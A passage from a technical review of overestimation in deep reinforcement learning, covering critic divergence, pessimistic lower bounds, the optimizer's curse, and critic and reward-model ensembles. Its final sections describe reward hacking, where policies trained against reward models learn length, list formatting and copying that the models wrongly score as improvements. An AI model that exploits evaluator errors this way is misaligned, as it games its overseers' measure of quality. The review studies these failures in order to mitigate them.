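*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the data fixed and increased the number of updates. Developers often want many updates per trial, because trials on a real robot are slow, but training then tends to fail. An earlier study had attributed this failure to overfitting to the first experiences. Hussing and colleagues repeated that study's experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC) on a simulated finger that spins an object. They collected 1,000 random samples, trained for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data, and then resumed normal training.

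During the updates without new data, the critic's estimates rose to extreme values, even for the state-action pairs it was training on, which an overfitted critic would have estimated accurately. More updates led to larger estimates and a longer delay before the agent improved. Many runs recovered as new data arrived, but some did not.

Hussing and colleagues made two changes that helped locate the cause of the divergence. The first was a penalty that kept the actor close to the logged actions. This made the divergence much smaller but did not eliminate it, and they concluded that unseen actions probably start it. The second was to replace Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each step using a running average of past squared gradients. In one version of the networks, plain gradient descent with momentum eliminated almost all of the divergence, while RMSProp, which keeps Adam's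 scaling but drops its momentum, made it worse. The scaling therefore seems to amplify the initial error. But with the more common ReLU networks, plain gradient descent made the actor diverge instead.

SAC already used the minimum of two critics in these experiments, but the failure still occurred. Selecting the largest of a set of random errors cannot explain the failure, since the estimates kept growing at actions in the data. The linear example above is a better model of it, although a real network adds further problems.

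Hussing and colleagues' remedy changes one line of the critic. The last layer computes Q̂ = w · φ(s, a), where φ is the list of numbers produced by the layers before it. Unit-ball normalization divides φ by its length:

Q̂(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)/‖φ(s, a)‖

The normalized list has length 1, so the magnitude of an estimate can't exceed ‖w‖, even at an action far from the data. Training can still raise this limit by increasing ‖w‖, and the critic can still rank actions wrongly within it, but the earlier layers can no longer inflate the estimates. With this change, the divergence in the finger experiment disappeared and the agent began to learn as soon as normal training resumed.

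Normalization also helped in ordinary training. On 15 control tasks with ten runs each, a method with normalization and 8 updates per trial step performed about as well on average as a standard method that used 32 updates and periodically reset the networks and retrained them from stored data. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random actions, while SAC with normalization learned to perform very well with just one update per step.

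Average performance still fell slightly when Hussing and colleagues increased the number of updates from 8 to 32, and resetting only the actor recovered much of the loss. On a hopping task, normalization worked better with one critic than with two, probably because taking the minimum of the two made the value estimates too low. In other environments a single critic was unstable, so taking the minimum and normalizing seem to address separate problems.

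### Data at the actor's own actions

*MAD-TD*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measures how well a critic extrapolates. Voelcker and colleagues trained TD3 on the dog-walking task, using normalization and two critics to prevent the known failures, and held out some of the logged data. They then reset the simulator to the held-out states and ran the current actor's action from each one. The critic's error was smallest on the training data, larger on the held-out logged actions, and largest on the actor's actions. Overestimation increased as they raised the number of updates per step from 1 to 8 and 16. Normalization thus prevented a complete breakdown but did not make the critic reliable on the actor's actions, which mattered most.

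The method replaces 5% of each training batch with predictions from a learned model of the environment. The model starts from a stored state and predicts the reward and next state for the action that the current actor would take. This was enough to remove the overestimation early in training, and on the dog tasks extra updates then left performance steady or improved it. The benefit disappeared when the model simulated random actions instead. It therefore depended on using the actor's own actions, which is hard to explain by random noise alone but fits both extrapolation and adversarial search.

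Voelcker and colleagues then tried to test the adversarial explanation. They ran a gradient attack on the actor's chosen action in three simulated humanoid tasks and measured how much the critic's estimate changed. The estimate changed less when training had included the model's predictions. This indicates a smoother critic, but it doesn't show that ordinary actor training finds the same weak points as the attack. A large change near the actor's action could also reflect a real difference in value.

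*An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Wang, Sudun and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence against random noise as the main cause. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. When the critic computed these from the current actor's actions, its estimates became strongly biased and the policy learned badly. Larger batches made little difference, though they should have helped if random variation between batches were the cause. Adding one stored action for every two of the actor's brought performance close to that of a version without the problem, and sometimes above it. The mismatch between stored and current actions was therefore the more likely cause, at least for this type of network.

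### General regularization and corrections for the critic

The largest comparison of remedies is by Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They built 64 versions of SAC by combining three kinds of change:

- a correction for the critic's bias, such as taking the minimum of two critics
- a general method for stabilizing neural networks, such as layer or spectral normalization, which restrain the critic's internal signals or its sensitivity to its input
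- a method to preserve the network's ability to learn, such as periodic resets

For each of the three kinds, the study tried three methods and no change, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. It tested them on 14 tasks, half from the DeepMind Control Suite, which mostly involves movement, and half from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects. Each combination had ten runs per task, with either 2 or 16 updates per step. To measure overestimation, the study compared the critic's estimates with returns from actual runs of the policy.

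The general methods and resets improved performance more than most of the critic corrections. Layer and spectral normalization also reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Adding a critic correction to an agent that already used either normalization or resets often made performance worse. Taking the minimum of two critics improved performance on movement tasks in the Control Suite but reduced it considerably on Meta-World.

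No single remedy worked everywhere. Layer normalization was essential for the dog tasks but did very badly on Meta-World, where spectral normalization was more useful. One critic correction, which adjusts its pessimism according to the rewards earned, did well on the Control Suite. Nauman and colleagues also tried layer normalization and resets on an agent that works from camera images, with three runs per task. Layer normalization reduced its score from 173 to 88 on one balancing task and from 727 to 680 on a running task. It raised the score from 75 to 116 on a hopping task, but the runs varied widely. The main results may therefore not extend beyond agents that receive positions and speeds directly.

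Overestimation may still be harmful. Outside the dog tasks, it had the strongest link with poor returns of all the quantities that Nauman and colleagues measured. In the dog tasks, the size of the critic's training gradients predicted poor returns better. Both results are correlations, so some of the critic's errors could be an effect of the policy failing rather than a cause of it.

If random selection alone were at work, the results would have favoured the minimum of two critics, which targets the resulting bias directly. The success of normalization fits the divergence explanation better, and Hussing and colleagues obtained similar gains on the dog tasks with a different form of normalization. However, a smoother critic also gives an adversarial search less to exploit, so Nauman and colleagues' results cannot distinguish the divergence explanation from the adversarial one.

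### Where the adversarial description holds

Fresh trials are the clearest difference between an actor and an attacker. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much these trials matter by training pairs of identical Q-learning networks on Atari games. One network chose the moves, and the other learned from the same stream of data without playing. The passive network usually failed to learn well, although the data were good enough for the active network. The two gave similar values to the moves the active network made, but agreed less about the others. After 100 million steps, they rated different moves highest in over 75% of states on average.

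In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. Neither network had a separate actor that followed a gradient, so a learner can badly overestimate values without one. In the other games, the passive network could still rank moves wrongly without such strong overestimation, because no trial tested the moves it ranked highest.

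The adversarial description therefore fits best when the critic is fixed and a gradient search can move far from its data, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. A stronger optimizer should find larger errors there. An online actor with few updates per trial is a weaker adversary, because new trials soon expose the errors it finds. Many updates between trials bring it closer to the offline case, but then the runaway estimates that Hussing and colleagues found can do more damage than the search itself. Normalization can control those estimates, but it doesn't ensure that the trained critic ranks actions correctly everywhere an optimizer might search.

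## What a value estimate needs to withstand a strong optimizer

A value estimate is safe to maximize if it never exceeds the true value of any action the optimizer can reach. It is also useful if it is close to the true value at a good action. An estimate can have a low average error without meeting either condition.

### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose an actor can choose among a million actions, the best of which is worth 8. The critic estimates every action's value exactly except one, which is worth 0 but which it estimates at 10. The critic's mean absolute error is 0.00001, and a test on 1,000 random actions would miss the flaw 99.9% of the time.

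A search that samples some actions at random and keeps the one with the highest estimate will find an overestimated action only if it samples that action.

| Actions compared | Chance of finding the flaw | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 10 |

The critic is the same in every row. A weak search does well with it, but a complete search always picks the worthless action, with a regret of 8. A gradient search might reach the flaw in a few steps if the critic slopes up towards it, or never if the flaw is an isolated spike. A mean error of ε over n actions allows an error of nε at one of them. With continuous torques, the error at a single action has no limit, because a huge error over a narrow enough range adds almost nothing to the average.

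Ordinary critics can have such flaws too. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes a choice among 1,000 actions that each return a reward of 0 or 1. The first returns 1 with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 trials in the log. The others return 1 with probability 0.01 and have one trial each. About ten of the bad actions will have returned 1 on their only trial and so have a perfect average, while the good action has almost certainly failed at least once. A program that picks the highest average therefore almost always picks a bad action, even though the mean error over the log is below 0.003.

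A limit on the worst error would solve the problem. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the overstatement is at most ε and the regret at most 2ε. But this is stricter than necessary, because overestimates and underestimates do different amounts of harm. Buckman and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ minₐ [Q(a⋆) − Q̂(a)] + maxₐ [Q̂(a) − Q(a)]

The first term is small if the critic gives at least one good action a fair estimate. The second is the largest overestimate for any action, so a single badly overestimated action makes it large. For the million actions, the terms are 8 − 10 = −2 and 10, which add up to the actual regret of 8.

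### The lower-bound argument

The second term disappears if the optimizer maximizes a lower bound instead of a best guess. Let L(a) be an estimate that never exceeds Q(a) for any action the optimizer can choose, and let â now be the action with the highest L. Then

1. Q(â) ≥ L(â), because L never exceeds Q.
2. L(â) ≥ L(a⋆), because â has the highest L.
3. Therefore Q(â) ≥ L(a⋆), and the regret Q(a⋆) − Q(â) is at most Q(a⋆) − L(a⋆).

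The first line rules out overstatement for any action, however the optimizer found it. The proof holds for a search of any strength, but a search that misses the highest L by some amount can add that amount to the regret. The proof also applies to a reward model that scores a language model's responses, because nothing in it is specific to critics.

The table compares two lower bounds for the arm's five torques. The first subtracts 12/√n from the critic's estimate, where n is the number of trials in the log. The second subtracts 5 from every estimate. Both are valid for these invented figures.

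| Torque | Trials n | True value Q | Estimate Q̂ | Q̂ − 12/√n | Q̂ − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 150 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| −1 | 240 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 310 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| +1 | 290 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| +2 | 10 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

With the first bound, the arm chooses +1, the best torque. The theorem guarantees a regret of at most 8.0 − 7.1 = 0.9, and the actual regret is zero. With the second bound, the arm chooses +2, as it would with the raw estimates, and the theorem guarantees only that regret is at most 5.2. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate makes them valid lower bounds but leaves their ranking unchanged. Buckman and colleagues call this "blind pessimism". A useful penalty has to be larger where the critic's estimates are more uncertain.

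The penalty also has to be large enough. If it were only 4/√n, the estimate for +2 would be 7.9, above its true value of 6.0 and above the 7.6 for +1, so the arm would choose +2 again.

### Validity at every action

A statistical bound always has some chance of failing, and that chance has to be limited across all the actions together. If each of a million bounds holds with 99.9% probability, about 1,000 of them will fail, and an optimizer that looks for the highest bound tends to pick one of those.

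Where each action has its own trials, making all the bounds hold at once is surprisingly cheap. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound for each of k actions at

average reward − √(ln(k/δ)/(2n))

and the chance that any of the k bounds fails is at most δ. With δ = 5%, going from one action to a million makes the penalty only about 2.4 times larger. In Buckman and colleagues' example, the penalty is 0.022 for the good action and 2.2 for each of the others. The good action's bound is about 0.97 and the others fall below zero, so the program now chooses correctly.

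This calculation doesn't carry over to a neural network with continuous actions, since most torques have never been tried. Any bound there depends on an assumption about how values at different torques are related, and data can check the bound only where there are data. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out records to set an error threshold that a chosen share of them, say 95%, falls within. The guarantee needs few assumptions, but it applies to records like those in the log, and an optimizer could still find the cases where the error exceeds the threshold. Upadhyay notes that the threshold serves as an overall scale rather than a guarantee for each state, and that the coverage guarantee holds when the threshold is computed, not throughout training.

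### Coverage

The regret bound depends on L only at good actions, so L can be far too low at bad actions without doing any harm. The data therefore need to cover only the good actions.

In the table, the best torque had 290 trials. With only 10, its bound would drop from 7.1 to 4.0, and pessimism would lead the arm to choose a torque of 0, with a regret of 2.0. The third line of the proof holds for any action in place of a⋆, so the chosen torque would still be guaranteed to be worth at least 5.4, the highest bound left in the table. When the log has little data on the best option, the optimizer can still do nearly as well as the best option on which the log has plenty.

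*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage with C⋆, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. For a single decision with one best action, C⋆ is 1 divided by that action's share of the log, or 1,000/290 ≈ 3.4 for the arm. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound then gives regret that shrinks as √(C⋆/N), apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the size of the log. C⋆/N equals 1 divided by the number of trials of the best action, so trials of other actions don't help. Older analyses typically required the data to cover every action.

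Rashidinejad and colleagues also found a case where pessimism is not the best approach. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, a program can pick the most common action, and its expected regret shrinks exponentially with N. The lower-bound method doesn't benefit from this, and they prove that it can't be optimal both here and at lower coverage unless its designer knows which case applies. Oddly, this exception concerns only the simplest problem, and the lower-bound method is optimal at every level of coverage when there are two or more states with a separate decision in each.

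Collecting more data won't fix poor coverage if the policy collecting it avoids certain actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out over ten stages, where an operator decides at each stage whether to replace it. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long log contains little data on running a worn machine.

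Buckman and colleagues tested these ideas on an 8-by-8 grid where a program had to learn from a fixed log. Ordinary value estimation did well on data from random moves and badly on data from a nearly optimal policy, because such a policy leaves most actions untried. Subtracting a penalty based on uncertainty worked better than the alternatives. A cruder penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the logged behaviour, did only somewhat better than plain imitation. It did not approach the optimum even with 200,000 records, because the penalty does not shrink as data is added.

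The researchers used only the cruder penalty for their neural networks because they knew of no usable measure of uncertainty for such networks. On four simplified Atari games, policies trained with this penalty matched the policy that collected the data when that policy was good, and could improve on it somewhat when it was more random. In Freeway, they barely beat imitation, while ordinary value estimation came close to optimal play on some of the datasets. Pessimism did worse there because it rejected good actions.

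Upadhyay tested an algorithm that subtracts κ times the disagreement among several value networks. Scores were scaled so that 100 is expert performance. In single runs with simulated robots, raising κ from 0 to 1 reduced the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task.

### Many-step problems

A lower bound is harder to construct when the critic's targets include its own values for later states. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, solve this for tasks of fixed length H, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm works backwards from the end:

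1. It sets the value after the last step to zero.
2. For each state and action at step h, it uses the log to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
3. It subtracts a penalty Γ that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error of that estimate for every state and action, and limits the result to the range of possible returns.
4. It picks the action with the highest result in each state, and uses that result as the state's value at step h − 1.

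Induction shows that the estimated values don't exceed the true values of the learned policy. The value after the last step is exact. If the estimates at step h + 1 don't exceed the true values, then the correct target computed from them doesn't exceed the true value at step h, and the penalty keeps the estimate at or below that target. The argument holds only if the penalty is valid at every step, because bootstrapping would carry an overestimate at a later step back to earlier states.

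Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is then at most

2 · (Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H), averaged over the path of the best policy

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts Γ. As in the one-step case, only the penalties along the best path count toward the bound. If those penalties are 0.1 at each of 100 steps, the regret bound is 20, out of a maximum return of 100. When the penalties shrink with the square root of the amount of data, cutting the bound to 2 takes 100 times as much data.

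Jin and colleagues separate two sources of regret, apart from imperfect optimization. One is the lack of data about the best policy, which they call intrinsic uncertainty. The other is "spurious correlation", their name for the learned policy's preference for actions that the same data happened to overrate. Pessimism removes the second source, but the first remains for any method. They prove that for every algorithm there is some task and dataset where the regret is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best path. Their own guarantee matches this limit up to a factor that depends on the number of features and the length of the task.

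Bootstrapping also makes the penalty larger. The next-state values and the current step's estimate come from the same log, so they are statistically dependent. The penalty therefore has to cover every value function the later steps might have produced. With H steps and a value that is a weighted sum of d known features, the penalty is proportional to dH. Using a separate part of the log for each step removes the dependence and replaces d with √d, but leaves each step with only 1/H of the data.

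Jin and colleagues prove that their penalties are valid for values that are linear in known features and for a more flexible class called kernel methods. A deep critic learns its own features, so these proofs don't cover it. The usual substitute is the disagreement, or the lowest estimate, among several critics. Chenreddy and Delage describe this as a proxy for a lower confidence bound.

### The optimizer's curse and its Bayesian correction

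Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the decision maker should expect the recommended option to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Smith and Winkler's first figures understated the effect when the options differ in value. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the corrected results below for an example with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, where each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.

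| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overstatement | Figure first printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times out of four, yet still overstates its value by more than half a standard deviation. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. In the post's example, a decision tree, chance determines the situation and the analyst then picks the better-looking of two options. Averaging the estimates of the chosen options overstates the value of the whole tree. A Bellman target has the same structure, with a choice inside an average, so it can be too high even when the choice is right.

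The curse leads to worse decisions when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as with the arm's 10 trials at +2. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before the analyst sees any estimates. Bayes' rule then gives an updated average for each option, called the posterior mean, and the analyst picks the option with the highest one. If the prior and the assumed distribution of errors are correct, the posterior mean is right on average given all the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so picking the highest posterior mean introduces no bias, however many options there are.

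Suppose the prior for the arm says that torques are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the result of a single trial has a variance of 40. If both distributions are normal, the posterior mean is

5 + w(Q̂ − 5), where w = 4/(4 + 40/n)

For +1, with 290 trials, w is 0.97 and the estimate falls only from 7.8 to 7.7. For +2, with 10 trials, w is 0.5 and the estimate falls from 9.2 to 7.1, so the arm correctly chooses +1. The corrected value for +2 is still above its true value of 6.0. The Bayesian method is less cautious than a lower bound because a posterior mean is right on average over many problems, while a lower bound has to hold in each one. It may therefore choose a promising option that a lower bound would reject.

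All of this depends on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, the estimate for +2 would fall only to 9.0, and the arm would choose it. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, objects to the method for this reason, asking where the analyst is supposed to get the prior and error distributions. The theorem can't be used to check them, because it averages over whichever distributions the analyst supplies and would still hold mathematically if the prior were badly wrong.

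The assumed distribution of errors matters especially when the optimizer is strong. The critic with a million actions has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. An analyst who modelled its errors as normal with that standard deviation, and used the arm's original prior, would lower the flawed estimate of 10 by only about 0.0001. The correction would be this small because the normal model describes the errors well for every action except the one the optimizer picks.

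### Three questions for any method

The lower-bound argument suggests three questions to ask of any method that is supposed to make an evaluator safe to optimize:

1. **Is its bound valid everywhere the optimizer can go?** A method can extend the region where the bound holds, or keep the optimizer inside a smaller region, as best-of-N sampling does by choosing only among responses that the reference model produced. A test on the training distribution is not enough if the optimizer can leave it.
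2. **Is the bound tight at good options?** If it isn't, the optimizer may reject them or, as with the constant penalty of 5, rank the options no better than before. Measuring this requires the true value of at least some good options, and not only evidence that the estimates are low.
3. **Which unverified assumption carries the bound?** It might be that values are linear in known features, that a prior is correct or that several critics make independent errors. What matters is whether the assumption holds at the options the optimizer selects, even if it fits the rest of the data well.

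## Ensembles and what their disagreement misses

A useful lower bound lies far below the estimate where the critic is unreliable and close to it elsewhere. A single neural network gives no direct measure of its own reliability, so researchers often train an ensemble of critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to be similar for logged actions, because all the critics were fitted to the same records, and to vary more for actions unlike the data. An algorithm can therefore subtract more where the estimates are more spread out. But the spread reflects only errors that vary between critics, and an optimizer can also exploit errors that they all share.

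### Pessimism from several critics

An algorithm can use the lowest of N estimates or subtract a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the two methods give nearly the same result, because the minimum lies a predictable number of standard deviations below the mean.

TD3 takes the minimum of two critics, which equals their mean minus half the gap between them. That half-gap averages 0.56 standard deviations. With N critics, the lowest estimate falls near the value that a single critic has about a 0.6/N chance of falling below. For ten critics, that chance is 6%, which puts the lowest estimate about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. For 50 critics, it is 1.2%, or about 2.2 standard deviations below.

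The log has many trials of the arm at a torque of +1, where the critics' estimates average 7.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. It has few trials at +2, where the estimates average 9.2 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The true values are 8.0 at +1 and 6.0 at +2.

| Critics | Standard deviations below the mean | Average minimum at +1 | Average minimum at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
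| 2 | 0.56 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

With two critics the arm would usually still choose +2, but ten are enough to favour the better torque. Adding more soon has little effect, since going from 50 to 500 lowers the minimum by only 0.8 standard deviations. Subtracting a multiple of the critics' spread can make the estimate as pessimistic as desired with only a few critics. Upadhyay's 2026 disagreement penalty works this way, and its poor hopping scores show that it can also reject good actions.

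The minimum of the critics' estimates is a valid lower bound on an action's value whenever at least one critic doesn't overrate the action. If each of ten critics independently had a 50% chance of overrating it, all ten would do so in only one of 1,024 cases. Critics trained on the same log are unlikely to err independently.

### SAC-N and gradient diversity

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, increased the number of critics in soft actor-critic (SAC) from two to N and called the result SAC-N. It uses the minimum of the N estimates in the critics' shared Bellman target and trains the actor to raise that minimum. They tested it on D4RL, a public collection of fixed logs, mostly from simulated robots. On D4RL's scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

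Across 18 logs from three walking and running robots, ordinary SAC had an average score of 16.2, while imitating the log averaged 49.9. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading earlier method that lowers the estimates of unlogged actions, averaged 73.7, and SAC-N averaged 84.5. SAC-N's policies also chose a wider range of actions than CQL's, so its higher average score didn't come from staying closer to the data.

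An and colleagues measured the penalty, which is the gap between the critics' mean and minimum estimates, on one HalfCheetah log. With ten critics, it was much larger for random actions than for logged ones throughout training, as intended. Adding critics widened this difference.

Ten critics were enough on HalfCheetah, but Hopper needed 200 to 500. An and colleagues traced the need for such large ensembles to the critics' slopes, meaning how fast each critic's estimate changes with the action. Suppose all the critics agree at a logged torque of +1. If the torque increases by k, each estimate changes by about k times that critic's slope, so the standard deviation of the estimates becomes about k times that of the slopes. If every slope were 1, all the critics would rate +1.5 half a point higher than +1 and still agree, so taking their minimum would not lower the estimate, even if all of them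 were wrong. With several joints, the slopes need to agree in only one direction for the actor to move away from the data in that direction.

The paper's second algorithm, EDAC, trains the critics to have different gradients at logged actions. It adds to their training loss a term, weighted by η, that is large when pairs of gradients point in similar directions. On a Hopper log from a mediocre policy, adding this term with 50 critics raised the score from 7.3 to 101.6, while SAC-N needed 500 critics to reach 100.3. Over the 18 logs, EDAC averaged 85.2.

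The right amount of diversity depends on the data. On a Hopper log of random actions, setting η to 1 cut the score from 25.3 to 6.7. On another Hopper log, the score was 101.0 at η = 1 but 20.6 at η = 5. An and colleagues chose N separately for each robot or log, and η for each log, so their averages benefit from tuning that someone with only offline data may be unable to do.

Training the critics directly to spread out their estimates produced returns of at most 511 on a Walker2d log, against 5,236 for EDAC. It also increased disagreement at logged actions, which led either to exploding estimates or to severe underestimation. EDAC keeps the estimates close together at logged actions and separates them at nearby actions. It does this whether or not the critics are wrong there, so its spread is partly a built-in measure of distance from the data. EDAC's high returns show that the spread works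 well as a penalty, but not that it measures the critics' errors.

### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N trains every critic on the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that sharing a target can turn the penalty into a bonus. They compared two ways to train the critics:

- **Shared targets:** every critic learns from r + γ(mean − standard deviation), computed over the whole ensemble at the next state.
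- **Independent targets:** critic i learns from r + γQ̂ᵢ(s′, a′), using only its own estimate. The algorithm subtracts the standard deviation afterwards, when it evaluates an action for the actor.

The problem with shared targets comes from how networks generalize. Subtracting a penalty from one action's training target can raise a network's value estimate for another action.

Suppose that before any bootstrapping, the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 at action A and 1.0 at action B. One logged record has B as its next action, and raising that record's target by 1 lowers the estimate at A by 0.8. With shared targets and γ = 0.9, B's penalty of 1.0 adds 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72 to the penalty at A. The total penalty at A is 0.2 − 0.72 = −0.52, which is a bonus of 0.52. With independent targets, each critic's own error at B carries over to A. If the errors at A and B are independent,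 their combined standard deviation at A is √(0.2² + 0.72²) ≈ 0.75, and subtracting it can't give a bonus because a standard deviation is never negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general result for extremely wide networks. They also found that shared targets gave at least one action a bonus in 221 of 1,000 random toy problems with linear critics. Independent targets keep the pessimistic estimate below the ensemble's own mean, but that estimate can still exceed the true value if the mean is too high.

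Their algorithm with independent targets, MSG, did best on a set of maze tasks. In these tasks, a four-legged robot must learn to reach the far corner using only logs of other journeys, and it earns a reward only at the goal. The table gives scores for MSG and two earlier methods.

| Maze and log | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
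| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets differed from MSG by only two lines of code, yet they failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics. On the easier walking and running tasks, a shared minimum over four critics did as well as MSG. Raising the number to 64 made it much worse on 7 of 12 logs but hardly changed MSG's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the results for SAC-N, which also uses a shared minimum and did well on similar logs with hundreds of critics. An and colleagues tuned the number of critics for each robot, which may explain part of the difference.

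Other details suggest that disagreement understated the critics' errors. MSG's best settings on the mazes subtracted 4 or 8 standard deviations, more than taking the minimum of 500 critics would. Most of these settings also included a separate penalty on unlogged actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this extra penalty could be necessary when a log contained only expert behaviour. They reason that an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions if it has no data on any.

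Ensembles whose critics share most of their weights need less compute, and they worked on the easier tasks but failed on the mazes at most settings. Training with 64 separate networks, however, ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with a single critic.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models aren't trained on Bellman targets, so they don't have this problem. But the zero point of their scores can differ between models and between prompts, so the scores need a common scale before the lowest one is of much use.

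Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, with different random seeds for the final layer and the data order. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, both to label the training comparisons and to measure the true quality of the responses later. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

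They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose four models give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 12. The mean is 4 and the minimum is 2. The variance is 16, so the third method gives 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 when λ = 0.1. One faulty model can therefore raise the mean much more than the other two combined scores.

In best-of-N sampling, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. All three ensemble methods (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean showed some with noisy labels.

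Reinforcement learning was harder to control. With PPO, the two pessimistic methods reduced overoptimization on their own but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality. The variance penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew by only about 20% under this penalty, but rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimized the mean.

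This experiment's setup favoured ensembles, because randomly flipped labels don't contain the systematic preferences that human annotators may share, such as a liking for long answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences instead. To vary the reward models more, they pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch, then fine-tuned each one five times. This produced 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes.

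The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful answers. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including on responses that models with different pretraining rated much lower. Ensemble members that differ only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues, are therefore likely to share more errors.

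Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. On the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the original policy in 90% of cases when the ensemble members had different pretraining, compared with 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. The method of combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually among the best. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensemble can therefore miss some of the failures that the ensemble misses.

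The researchers also looked for ways in which reinforcement learning had changed the responses, and found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

- Answers in list format rose from about 8% of the helpfulness data to about 50% of the trained policy's responses.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
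- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers.

All five reward models scored these changes as improvements. The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and copying, but training amplified both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training data, but that far from it all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agree, so a penalty on disagreement is close to zero.

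### The error that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help when its members share some of their errors. Suppose J evaluators score a response on a common scale, and write the error of evaluator j as

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

where c is the common-mode error, which is the same for every evaluator, and uⱼ is specific to evaluator j. All these parts are independent and average zero over the candidate responses. If each evaluator's total error has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, then c has variance ρσ² and each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

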